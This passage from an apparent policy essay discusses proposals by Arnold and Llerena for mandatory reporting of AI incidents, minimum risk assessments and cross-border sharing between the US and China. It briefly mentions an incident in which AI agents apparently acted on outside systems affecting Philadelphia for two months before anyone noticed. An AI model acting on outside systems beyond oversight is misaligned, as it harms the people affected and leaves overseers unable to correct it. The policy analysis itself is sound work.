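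A company that did have to report would need to give little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report any unexpected event that reveals a failure of safety or security, or advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, even if it hurt no one. The requirement would also cover models that companies use only internally. They point out that under a voluntary system, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A duty that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage.

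If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it can report less by making fewer or weaker assessments, so Arnold and Llerena want a legal minimum for assessments. No reporting rule would have helped Philadelphia for the first two months, because Anthropic did not know there was anything to report. To address this, lawmakers could also require companies to record what their agents do on outside systems and review those records within a set time.

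Arnold and Llerena would allow slower reporting for many incidents, including ones like the attack on Hugging Face, so that engineers could deal with the problem before writing it up. That is sensible for a report to a regulator, but a foreign victim would still need the basic facts at once.

Even a good domestic law sends the report to the company's own government. Arnold and Llerena, who have sharing with allies in mind, note that some state laws restrict sharing what companies report about their internal models, although the European Union's AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that sign an agreement. An American reporting law would correct for a company's wish to protect its share price, but it could make national bias worse, because the White House would know about the incident and could decide not to tell Beijing. Only an agreement between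 the two governments could require it to, and the channel Bessent proposed in September would be the obvious one to use.
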